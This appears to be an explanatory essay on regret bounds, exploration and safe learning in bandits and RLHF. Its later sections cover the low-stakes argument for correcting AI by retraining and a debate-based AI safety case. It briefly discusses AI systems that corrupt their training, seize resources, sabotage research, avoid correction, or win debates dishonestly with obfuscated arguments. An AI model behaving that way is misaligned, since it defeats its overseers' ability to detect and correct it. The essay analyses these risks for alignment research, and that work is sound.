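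Suppose an agent can give answers of 100, 200 or 300 words, with true rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Its model class contains only functions in which reward is proportional to length. Every such function with a positive slope ranks the longest answer first, so the agent always writes 300 words. It soon learns that this answer is worth 0.3 and infers that the 100-word answer is worth 0.1. Its estimate for the answer it gives is correct, but it earns 0.3 less per round than it would with the 100-word answer. Regret therefore grows linearly, reaching 3,000 after 10,000 rounds. Fresh feedback doesn't help because no result contradicts the model.

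A similar failure may explain why the policy that Gauthier, Bach and Jordan simulated was most likely to drift away from the best choice when its reward model was too small. A larger class of functions is more likely to contain the true reward function, but it can also make exploration harder. In the example with spikes, an optimistic agent would have done well with linear functions alone, but it fails because its class also contains neural networks.

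### When correcting one estimate disturbs another

So far, the agent has directly measured the reward of each choice. In a game or a robotics task, the value of an action also depends on what happens later, and many algorithms estimate that value by bootstrapping. Their training target is the immediate reward plus their own estimate of the best value available from the next state, so only the immediate reward is newly measured.

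In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call the self-correction that occurs in bandits "corrective feedback" and show that bootstrapping can prevent it. In one of their examples, an agent starts at the root of a seven-state tree, goes left or right at each step, and receives a reward after acting at one of the four final states. It visits the root in every episode but each final state much less often. Errors at the final states therefore persist, and the agent copies them into its estimates for earlier states. Its function approximator also shares parameters between states, so an update near the root can make a correct estimate at a final state wrong.

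This can be very slow to resolve. Kumar and colleagues construct problems on trees of depth *H* where Q-learning, a standard bootstrapping algorithm, needs a number of updates that grows like (1/γ)^*H*, if it converges at all. Here γ, a number below 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. The features can represent the true values almost perfectly and the agent has data on every transition, so neither a poor model class nor a lack of exploration causes the problem.

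They also tested a neural network on small problems where they could calculate the true values. With true values as targets, errors in the states the policy visited most fell until the network converged. With bootstrapping, those errors rose for long periods. Unlike the passive agents in the tandem experiments, these agents failed on data they had collected through their own choices.

The remedy, also called DisCor, gives more weight to training examples whose targets are probably accurate, so learning tends to spread backwards from the final states. On several robotic manipulation tasks, it achieved a final success rate 50% higher than soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. The problem doesn't arise when a language model receives a single score for a complete answer and the training uses that score directly, because there is no later state whose value must be estimated.

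### The base model limits the search

A language model has an advantage over a bandit agent that starts from nothing, because its *base model* (the model before reinforcement learning) already makes some good answers much more likely than random text.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate two costs of learning, the number of answers that receive a reward label and the number that the algorithm samples. Its target is the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting β times the KL divergence from the base model. They measure coverage by *C*, the largest factor by which this ideal policy increases any answer's probability. In the worst case, any algorithm must sample a number of answers that is at least of the order of

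min(*C*, e^(*R*/β)),

where *R* is the maximum reward. Suppose one answer is worth 1 and all others 0, and β is 0.05. If the base model gives the good answer once in a million replies, the ideal policy gives it 99.8% of the time, and *C* is about a million. The algorithm may then need about a million samples to find the answer.

XPO, an optimistic algorithm, can need far fewer labels. When the reward is linear in *d* features, it gets within ε of the ideal with about *d*²/ε² labels, however poor the coverage. But Foster and colleagues know of no efficient way to run it. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws extra samples from the base model to narrow the search before collecting labels. It needs few labels, and its running time grows only polynomially with *C*. They prove that changing the training objective alone can't achieve both.

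### Comparisons that leave the important question open

Optimism has a further problem in RLHF, because a comparison between two answers shows only which is better, not how good either one is. In *online RLHF*, developers collect new comparisons as the policy changes. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examines VPO, an optimistic algorithm for online RLHF in which the current policy generates both answers.

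In the paper's example, answer A is worth 1 and answers B and C are worth 0. VPO estimates rewards relative to a fixed baseline, which in the simplest case is A. If the first comparison doesn't include A, the agent learns nothing about how B or C compares with it. As far as the agent knows, either could be far better than A, so the optimistic policy gives B and C nearly all the probability, and the next comparison almost certainly leaves out A too. With at least 16% probability, the agent loses at least 0.5 per round for ½ e^(*R*/β) rounds. If *R* is 1 and β is 0.05, that is more than 240 million rounds.

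Always comparing a new answer with one from the base model can also fail. If the base model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins, so the labels barely distinguish good new answers from excellent ones. Li and Yan instead compare the current policy's answer with the previous policy's, so the standard rises as the policy improves. They prove that the method's regret depends only polynomially on the maximum reward and the number of answers, but the bound includes the square of the number of answers, so it is useless when there are 10⁵⁰⁰ of them.

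The algorithm by Ben Yahmed and colleagues can generalize between answers. It picks the pair with the highest sum of both estimated rewards and the uncertainty about the difference between them. When reward is linear in *d* features, its regret grows like *d*√*T* plus a term of the order of κ*d*³, ignoring logarithms. The constant κ is large when some comparisons are very one-sided, and it exceeds 22,000 if rewards range from −5 to 5. The researchers conclude that learning from comparisons is as efficient as learning from direct rewards. That is true in the long run, but with 10 features and this κ, the κ*d*³ term in the bound stays larger than the *d*√*T* term for about a trillion rounds. The algorithm beat most of its rivals in simulations with only 2,000 rounds, so the bound is probably loose.

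### Why greedy sampling can be enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that an agent can learn without an exploration bonus. In each round, their algorithm finds the reward function that best fits the comparisons so far and adopts the policy that would be ideal if that function were correct. It then compares an answer from this policy with one from the base model. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

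Without a KL penalty, a greedy agent can abandon a good option after one unlucky trial. With the penalty, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal policy for any reward function gives each answer at least e^(−1/β) times its probability under the base model. The agent therefore never completely abandons an answer that the base model can give. The penalty also makes the loss roughly proportional to the square of the error in the estimated reward, so small errors cause little loss. If errors shrink like 1/√*t*, their squares shrink like 1/*t* and add up to only about ln *T* over *T* trials.

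This does not contradict the other results, because the regret bound contains a factor of e^(1/β). In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, β was 1, so the factor was only about 2.7, and greedy sampling did almost as well as optimism. At a β of 0.05, the factor is about 485 million. The same exponential appears in the sampling bound by Foster and colleagues and in how long VPO can remain stuck. Li and Yan report that OpenAI used values of around 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, those values would make the factor at least 10²¹.

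The algorithms also collect different comparisons. In the example with A, B and C, the base model gives all three answers equally often, so the greedy algorithm would include A in at least a third of its comparisons and soon identify A as the best answer. But the greedy bound also requires realizability and a small eluder dimension, so it doesn't solve the needle problem for a general neural network.

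Finally, the logarithmic bound measures regret against the ideal policy under the KL penalty, so missing a good answer counts for less when the base model rarely gives it. With β at 0.05, if the base model gives the only good answer once in a million replies, an agent that never finds it loses about 0.31 per round by this measure. If the base model gives it once in a trillion replies, the ideal policy gives it only about once in 2,000, and the agent loses 0.00002 per round, even though a user who received that answer would still gain a full point of true reward.

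## What regret and PAC guarantees leave open about single actions

Regret is a total, so a limit on regret leaves open how much an agent can lose through any single choice. An agent's *error* in a round is the average reward it loses by not choosing the best option. A total regret of 1,000 over a million rounds may come from a million errors of size 0.001 or from a thousand errors of size 1. If the agent prescribes drugs, the small errors could be mild side effects in every patient, and the large ones severe complications in a thousand patients. A regret bound does not distinguish between these cases, which matters for any safety argument that relies on such a bound.

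### Five kinds of guarantee

The table compares five guarantees from the theory of bandits and reinforcement learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and ε is an error size.

| Guarantee | What it limits | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative regret | The sum of all errors | A few disastrous choices at any time |
| Simple regret | The error of the option recommended after a test phase | Any errors during the test phase |
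| PAC | The number of errors larger than one chosen ε | Errors just below ε forever |
| Uniform-PAC | The number of errors larger than ε, for every ε at once | A disastrous choice after a long good run |
| Uniform last-iterate | The error in every round *t*, by a limit that shrinks as *t* grows | Disastrous choices in early rounds |

The last three hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where developers choose δ in advance. In the remaining runs, anything can happen.

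Suppose a PAC guarantee sets ε at 0.01 and allows 1,000 larger errors. An agent that makes only errors of 0.001 satisfies it, because errors that small don't count, and so does an agent that makes 1,000 errors of size 1. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, point out that many PAC algorithms stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the best. An agent using one of these algorithms could lose almost 0.01 in every round, or nearly 10,000 over a million rounds.

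Dann and colleagues introduced uniform-PAC to prevent this. It requires the limit on the number of errors to hold for all values of ε at once, so with probability at least 1 − δ the errors shrink towards zero. But a limit of 1,000/ε², for example, still allows about 1,000 errors of size 1, and they can come at any time. In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that a guarantee that allows this is unsuitable for clinical trials, where later patients should benefit from the data on earlier ones.

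Their uniform last-iterate guarantee limits the error in each round separately. They prove that this limit generally can't shrink faster than 1/√*t*. If the error in round *t* is 0.5/√*t*, the total over a million rounds is again about 1,000, but the error falls from 0.5 in the first round to 0.0005 in the last. The guarantee gives little protection in early rounds. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit for one of their algorithms, with two options and δ = 0.01, is above 1 in round 10 and about 0.006 in round one million.

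Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes *policy certificates*, which use the data so far to calculate an upper limit on the current policy's error. If developers have somewhere safe to collect data, they can handle the early rounds by delaying deployment until that limit is low enough.

### Why low regret requires bad choices

UCB1 does not meet the uniform last-iterate guarantee. Its confidence widths grow with ln *t*, so the agent keeps returning to every bad option. Any algorithm with low regret on every problem has to do something similar.

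Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985. As Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, explain, the theorem applies to algorithms that are *consistent*, meaning that on every problem in a given class, the expected number of times they choose an inferior option grows more slowly than any power of *T*, the number of rounds. In the long run, such an algorithm must try each inferior option at least about

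ln *T* / *d*

times on average. Here *d* is the KL divergence between the inferior option's rewards and the best option's. It measures how quickly trials of the inferior option would show that it isn't as good as the best one.

For treatments that cure 40% and 60% of patients, *d* is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.081. The doctor must therefore give the worse treatment to about 114 of the first 10,000 patients and 170 of the first million. Even a treatment that cures nobody must go to about 15 of the first million. These figures are approximate because the theorem describes long-run growth. The upper bound for UCB1 also grows logarithmically, but with a larger constant.

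Fewer trials aren't enough. Suppose the doctor makes only half as many. The treatment with the poor record might really cure slightly more than 60% of patients, and its results so far might be bad luck. Each trial makes this less likely, on average by a factor of e^0.081, but after half the required trials the probability is still about 1/√*T*. In that case the doctor would withhold the better treatment from almost all *T* patients. The expected number who receive the wrong treatment is therefore about √*T*, or 1,000 when *T* is a million, which grows faster than consistency allows.

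An algorithm can stop making bad choices only if there is some risk that it gives up the best option. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can combine a PAC guarantee for small ε with expected regret that grows more slowly than *T* on every two-option problem. *Elimination algorithms* permanently drop an option once the data show, with high confidence, that another is better. Liu and colleagues prove that several of these algorithms meet the uniform last-iterate guarantee at nearly the best possible rate. But with a probability of up to δ, such an algorithm drops the best option and loses reward in every later round.

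The lil' UCB algorithm is an intermediate design whose confidence widths depend on how often the agent has tried the option, not on the round number *t*. It tries bad options only finitely often, but Liu and colleagues show that it can still make an error of order *t*^(−1/4) in a late round. At round one million, that is about 0.03 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants.

### Testing first and choosing afterwards

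*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) motivates simple regret, the error of the final recommendation, by contrasting clinical trials with product testing. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient's outcome counts, whereas a cosmetics company testing several creams cares mainly about the one it eventually sells.

Low cumulative regret gives some control over simple regret. If the company picks one of its past rounds at random and recommends the option it used then, the expected simple regret equals the average regret per round. With a total regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, this average is 0.001. The company could lose exactly 0.001, if every past round lost that amount, or it could have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1, if 1,000 rounds lost 1 each and the rest lost nothing.

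But an algorithm that keeps its cumulative regret very low can't make the best recommendations in the long run. Suppose its expected cumulative regret after *n* rounds is at most a constant times *g*(*n*) on every problem where rewards are 0 or 1. Bubeck and colleagues take any three or more options with different success rates below 100%. They prove that for some ordering of these options, the expected simple regret is at least

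(Δ/2) e^(−*D* *g*(*n*)),

where Δ is the gap between the two best options and *D* is a constant that depends on the success rates. A smaller *g*(*n*) makes this lower limit larger.

The proof considers runs in which the best option fails every time the agent tries it. To keep its regret low, the agent must soon neglect an option that keeps failing, so it tries the best option only about *g*(*n*) times. The chance that all these trials fail shrinks exponentially with *g*(*n*), and when they do, the agent can't tell from the data which option is best.

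For UCB1, *g*(*n*) is ln *n*, so the simple regret shrinks at best like a power of *n*. If the agent instead divides its trials evenly, the simple regret shrinks exponentially with *n*. Suppose a trial gives each of the doctor's two treatments to 500 patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the worse treatment comes out ahead is at most about 2 in a billion, but the expected number of cures is 100 lower than if all 1,000 patients had received the better treatment. Bubeck and colleagues found, in theory and in simulations, that algorithms designed for low cumulative regret can still make better recommendations than an even split when the number of rounds is small or moderate.

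### Rare runs with enormous regret

Many regret bounds concern *expected* regret, the average over possible runs. An expected regret of 1,000 could mean that the learner makes a million errors of size 1 in one run out of 1,000 and no errors in the rest.

Fan and Glynn show that algorithms that exactly achieve the Lai–Robbins limit have a milder form of this problem. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, and the mean rewards of the two options differ by 1. Over a million rounds, such an algorithm typically has a regret of about 28, with a standard deviation of about 11. The probability of a regret above *x* is very roughly 1/*x*, even when *x* is a sizeable fraction of the number of rounds, so the probability of a regret above 100,000 is on the order of 1 in 100,000. If regret followed a bell curve with the same center and standard deviation, a regret that large would be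 practically impossible.

These failures start when the best option happens to give unusually low rewards. About ln *T* of them can be enough to make the agent neglect that option for most of the run. Because the agent keeps testing the options it favours, it would need a number of unusually high rewards proportional to *T* to overrate an inferior option for equally long. Fan and Glynn prove that even in runs with very large regret, the estimates for inferior options are usually accurate.

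The tail is lighter when rewards are 0 or 1. For treatments that cure 60% and 40%, the formula for KL-UCB, a refinement of UCB1, gives a probability of roughly 1/*x*^1.8. If the worse treatment cures 59%, the exponent falls to 1.03. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much more general rewards. It proves an upper limit on the probability of large regret. For rewards with finitely many possible values, it proves a sharper upper limit that matches the lower limit. It also shows that the property that forces a 1/*x* tail on every problem is absent from two common classes, rewards within fixed bounds and rewards with a bounded moment. Large regret may therefore be less likely on some problems in these classes.

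Algorithms with a 1/*x* tail have almost no margin for a wrong assumption. KL-UCB for normal rewards assumes that their variance is known. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the expected number of bad choices grows almost as fast as √*T* or faster, rather than like ln *T*. Ignoring constants, √*T* is 1,000 at a million rounds, while ln *T* is about 14. Any underestimate of the variance makes the number grow like a power of *T*, but for a slight underestimate the power is so small that the difference would take a very long time to appear. Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect.

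More exploration makes large regret less likely. If UCB explores 1 + *b* times as much, the probability of a regret above *x* falls to roughly 1/*x*^(1+*b*) or less. Doubling exploration would then cut the chance of a regret above 100,000 from roughly 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 10 billion. It would also double expected regret, and Fan and Glynn prove that no algorithm can get this protection with lower expected regret.

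### Traps

So far, the agent could always return to the best option after a mistake. A *trap* is a state where this is no longer possible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which one of two actions earns 1 in every round and the other moves the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever. An agent that doesn't know which action is which can find out only by risking the trap, so every algorithm has regret proportional to *T* in at least one of the two possible worlds.

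An agent that immediately enters the trap loses about a million in reward over a million rounds because of that one action. Some definitions of regret don't count this loss because they compare the agent with the best policy in the states the agent has reached. Every action in the trap earns 0, so the agent's later choices are as good as any and its regret stops growing. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for this kind of regret eventually enter every trap they encounter if they explore at random.

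Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, separate the hidden part of the loss. They compare the agent with a *mentor*, such as a human surgeon who supervises a robotic one. Let *s*ₜ be the agent's state in round *t*, *a*ₜ its action, *u*ₜ the state the mentor would have reached by acting alone from the start, and *m*(*s*) the mentor's action in state *s*. The regret is the expected sum over all rounds of

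[*r*(*u*ₜ, *m*(*u*ₜ)) − *r*(*s*ₜ, *m*(*s*ₜ))] + [*r*(*s*ₜ, *m*(*s*ₜ)) − *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)].

The first bracket is the loss from being in a worse state, and the second is the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the same state. Once the agent is in the trap, the second bracket is zero, so the first is the entire loss.

### Keeping close to a safe default

An agent can limit its losses while learning if it has a default option that is known to be acceptable. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces a setting in which the agent's total reward must always stay above a fixed share of what the default would have earned. Its example is a company that wants to test new website designs but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue.

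Conservative UCB finds the option UCB would choose and makes a pessimistic estimate of the total reward it would have after playing that option. It plays the option if the estimate meets the requirement and otherwise plays the default. Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round, a new option might earn nothing, and the agent must earn at least 90% of the default's total. After nine rounds of the default, the agent has earned 4.5, which is 90% of what the default would earn in ten rounds, so it can try the new option in round 10. This caution adds a fixed amount to the regret bound, whereas building up a large reserve before exploring would multiply the bound.

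The method assumes that the default is safe, and it protects only the running total. Even if the company accepted a loss of only 0.2%, it could lose 1,000 over a million rounds, so 2,000 of those rounds could earn nothing. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) contrasts such cumulative limits with the much stronger requirement that every option the agent plays be safe.

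*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) tightens the limit on total loss with an algorithm whose expected loss relative to a fixed baseline grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The baseline chooses at random and gives every option some chance, so the agent also learns while following it. None of these limits on total loss would prevent a single fatal action.

### Asking for help

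An agent can avoid a trap without testing it if someone else already knows where it is. In Kosoy's method, the agent can delegate an action to an advisor. The agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, and acts alone only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. The method requires an advisor that never enters a trap and has at least a minimum probability of taking the best action.

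For an agent that plans about a million rounds ahead, Kosoy's regret bound is on the order of 32,000, with about 32 delegations. Both figures omit factors that grow with the number of hypotheses. The analysis requires finitely many states and actions, and a set of hypotheses that includes the truth.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set a stricter goal. They want the total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. Low average regret does not ensure this. If each error of 0.001 is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving a million of them is about e^(−1,000). To keep the total risk at 1% over a million rounds, the risk per round must average about one in 100 million.

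"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that without further assumptions, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The paper's positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also requires *local generalization*, meaning that an action the mentor takes in one situation would be almost as safe in a similar situation as what the mentor would do there.

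The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this approach to agents that must also earn reward. The agent predicts what the mentor would do. It takes that action if it has seen the mentor take it in a sufficiently similar state, and otherwise asks the mentor. Both its regret against the mentor and its number of questions grow more slowly than *T*, even when traps exist. The agent may still enter a trap if the mentor would.

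For states described by *n* numbers, both bounds grow roughly like *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). Ignoring other factors, this is about 32,000 over a million rounds when *n* is 1 and more than 500,000 when *n* is 10. In the second case, the agent might need help in half of all rounds. The proof also assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

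## The low-stakes argument for correcting AI systems by continued training

A limit on total regret gives little protection against a single disastrous action, but it may be enough if no single action can do much harm. In 2021 Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiments with RLHF on robots and Atari games, based an argument about AI alignment on this case. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

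When stakes are low, developers can train the system on the decisions it actually faces and don't have to guess in advance which ones will be difficult. When circumstances change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the errors add up to much. Developers still need a good objective, meaning a score that rewards the right behaviour on those decisions.

The condition is demanding, because it excludes any AI system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. Christiano proposed the low-stakes case as a well-defined part of the alignment problem that researchers could work on first, leaving catastrophes for later. He did not claim that the real world meets the condition. Even the low-stakes case can be dangerous, because if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, their situation can deteriorate through thousands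 of decisions that each matter very little.

### The bound and what it is worth

Let *U*ₜ(*y*) be the expected value of the future if the system gives output *y* at decision *t* and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later decision. The argument uses three quantities:

- ρ, the most that a single decision can change this value;
- *k*, the retraining delay, which means that developers can train on everything up to decision *t* before the system makes decision *t* + *k*;
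- *T*, the total number of decisions.

The target is a system whose total value falls short of an aligned system's by at most O(ρ*k*√*T*), that is, a constant times ρ*k*√*T*.

The derivation is simplest when *k* is 1. Let *a*ₜ be the aligned output at decision *t* and *y*ₜ the actual one, so the loss from that decision is *U*ₜ(*a*ₜ) − *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ). Since *U*ₜ assumes aligned behaviour after decision *t*, *U*ₜ(*y*ₜ) = *U*ₜ₊₁(*a*ₜ₊₁). Adding up the losses cancels every term between the first and the last, which leaves the system's total shortfall. Limiting the shortfall is therefore an ordinary regret problem in which each decision loses at most ρ.

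Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts the system's parameters slightly after each decision to reduce the loss. With a step size of η, the standard analysis bounds regret by *A*/η + *B*η*T*. The first term reflects how far the parameters must move, and the second reflects overreaction to individual decisions. The best step size makes both terms proportional to √*T*. Christiano multiplies this bound by *k* to account for the delay.

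Suppose the total value at stake is 1, and ignore constants. With a delay of 1,000 decisions and a million total decisions, *k*√*T* is a million. If one decision can lose up to a millionth of the total value, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because it equals everything at stake. If one decision can lose only up to a billionth, the bound is 0.001.

However, that second figure doesn't depend on retraining. If each of a million decisions can cause a loss of at most a billionth, the total loss can't exceed 0.001, even if every decision is wrong. The bound is lower than the number of decisions multiplied by the stakes only when *k* is smaller than √*T*. For example, with a delay of 10 decisions and stakes of a millionth, the bound is 0.01, while a million wrong decisions could cause a total loss of 1.

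A long delay need not raise the limit so much if the mathematics behind the bound applies. Developers could run 1,000 separate learners and give each one every thousandth decision, so that its feedback always arrives in time for its next decision. The limit is then proportional to ρ√(*kT*), which is about 0.03 for stakes of a millionth and a delay of 1,000.

### Neural networks and unmeasurable utilities

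SGD has such a bound only when the loss is *convex*, meaning that the loss at the average of two parameter settings is never higher than the average of their losses. A learner moving downhill on a convex loss can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Neural network losses are not convex.

Christiano replies that a failure to find the best parameters would hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike. He thinks the relevant regret is relative to the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He regards the resulting bound as a plausible heuristic, and wrote that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it.

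Some later experiments fit the argument less well. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, policies that had already overoptimized did not recover when they kept training with better reward models. Comparing the system with the best learnable model may also be too lenient. If a developer would otherwise leave the work to people, and people would do it better than either the system or that model, it matters little how close the two are.

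Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to look for principled reasons to trust AI systems, notes that some reinforcement learning algorithms are guaranteed to converge to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour, but that neural networks are not. It plans to prove results that assume certain properties of the training process, rather than try to prove such guarantees for networks.

The argument also assumes that developers can measure *U*ₜ. Often they can't, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. Christiano accepts this and asks only that the system do as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people can know at the time. The system no longer has to generalize far beyond its training data, but the argument relies more on the objective, which must score every new kind of decision correctly as it arises.

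### When no available model is good enough

Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed the delegation method for avoiding traps, has raised another objection to relying on regret bounds. She was considering defining alignment by such a bound, with the AI learning what its user believes and wants. If the user's beliefs are too complex for any of the AI's models, realizability fails and the bound guarantees nothing. The AI might then be able to cause a catastrophe without being powerful enough to know that it shouldn't.

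The convex bound in Christiano's argument is less fragile because it doesn't require any model to be exactly true. It limits how much worse the system can do than the best model of its kind. But if no model of that kind is aligned, the bound guarantees only that the system does almost as well as the best misaligned one.

Kosoy's remedy is a second requirement, which must hold even when the AI's models are wrong. Suppose the developers may one day replace the AI with an ideal successor. The AI passes if the expected future is at least as good when the AI runs until the replacement as when a safe baseline policy runs until then. The same must hold if any other event triggers the replacement. If the comparison left out the successor, an AI could pass while destroying opportunities that only a better system would have used.

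She argues that an AI could meet this requirement by following the baseline unless its tested predictions of the user's judgments support a different action. She also sees a difficulty if alignment turns out to need debate, because however well the AI predicts the user's answer to a question, it can't be certain that no further rebuttal would change that answer.

### A safety case built on retraining

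Debate and retraining are both central to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A *safety case* sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The proposal outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

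In debate training, two AI systems argue about an answer, a simulated human judge decides who won, and the result determines their rewards. The hope is that people can recognize a flaw that another AI points out, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. After deployment, the developers continue to use debates to evaluate every action the agent takes, and they retrain it every *k* steps. The company checks the final paper more thoroughly and uses it only if it survives several separate debates.

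The safety case has four key claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Retraining keeps the error rate during deployment below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at an error rate of ε.

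Buhl and colleagues concede that claims 3 and 4 fail when stakes are high. Claim 4 fails by definition, because a few errors are then enough to cause a disaster. Claim 3 fails because developers can no longer safely let the system make mistakes and retrain it afterwards. Buhl and colleagues hope to reduce these problems by having debates assess many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. This might make claim 3 hold, but would only partly fix claim 4.

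Claim 4 needs care even in a low-stakes setting. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and ε is 1%, so it makes about ten errors. The safety case treats every error as if an adversary had chosen it, so it works only if sabotage requires considerably more than ten bad actions. The error rate must also hold within each run, because an average of 1% over a hundred runs would allow one run in which every action was bad. In the discussion below the online version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a member of the team called claim 4 the "weakest part" and a stop-gap.

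Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound of O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*) for a version of the argument that measures losses instead of counting disasters. The second term comes from errors that debate training leaves in place, and grows in proportion to the number of decisions, *T*. If ε′ is 1%, the second term overtakes the first after 10 billion decisions when *k* is 1,000, and after a million when *k* is 10. More frequent retraining shrinks only the first term.

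The argument also assumes that the system does not choose its behaviour to avoid correction. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of any robust way to establish this a major gap. Overall, they conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Debates that nobody can settle

Claim 2 depends on honest debaters being able to win. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the safety case, described experiments in which people debated physics problems. Dishonest debaters could win with long, complicated arguments that contained a flaw neither side could find. The researchers fixed several other problems but got stuck on this one, known as *obfuscated arguments*.

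The safety case relies on a protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). A prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each claim a probability. To win, the prover has to show where those probabilities are wrong, so an argument no longer succeeds by default when nobody can find its flaw.

This protocol also rejects correct arguments that are too delicate. An argument that depends on 100 independent steps all being correct has a 90% chance of holding if each step is 99.9% certain, but only a 37% chance if each is 99% certain. Human judgments are rarely precise enough to tell these cases apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not greatly change the conclusion. Without stability, the protocol is less useful, but an honest estimator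 can still defeat false arguments. A corrected definition of stability has since fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

Training may not produce honest debaters, even if a proof shows that they can win. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this as an online learning problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They prove that the number of wrong answers can't exceed the sum of the two debaters' regrets, where a critic's regret excludes debates it had no chance of winning. The worst-case number of losses can be a very poor measure by comparison, because a critic may face only correct answers. Every critic therefore has the same worst case, including one that never exposes a mistake. In one example, debaters that are optimal by this measure can get at least a quarter of all answers wrong on average, while using regret limits the expected total to 1.5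 wrong answers, however long training lasts.

Their results are less encouraging when the judge makes mistakes. In ordinary online learning, a good algorithm's error rate approaches the share of labels that are wrong. In learning by debate, the system receives only the judge's verdict on a particular debate, not the true answer. Lechner and colleagues construct problems where a learner with a perfect judge makes at most *d* mistakes, but each wrong verdict can cause on the order of *d* more. If *d* is 20 and 1% of verdicts are wrong, up to about 20% of answers could be wrong, ignoring constants. These are worst cases, and ordinary noise may do less harm, but they suggest that ε′ could be much higher than the judge's error rate.

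Experiments can't yet settle the question. Irving said in the interview that debates between today's models lose accuracy after a few turns, and that no current oversight method is certain to work at scale.

### Is alignment research low-stakes?

The safety case treats AI research, including alignment research, as a low-stakes activity when the agent works in isolation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which three of the safety case's four authors co-wrote, gives a reason to doubt this. It considers a plan in which AI agents produce the evidence that the next, more capable model is safe. Most sciences correct their mistakes when later experiments expose them, but under this plan an error may not be exposed until a dangerous model is deployed.

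The decision to deploy that model has a large ρ by Christiano's definition, even if each research result behind it has a small one. Small errors can also combine in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose each of three safety tests misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three miss it 0.1% of the time if their failures are independent, but perhaps almost 10% of the time if they share a mistaken assumption. AI agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to make related errors. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate may not help, because existing protocols have no good way to combine evidence of this kind.

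## When deployed models shape the data they are retrained on

Christiano's low-stakes argument relies on developers retraining a system when circumstances change, but sometimes the system changes the circumstances. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. If a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and congest it. The next model learns from data the last model helped produce, and its own predictions will change the data again.

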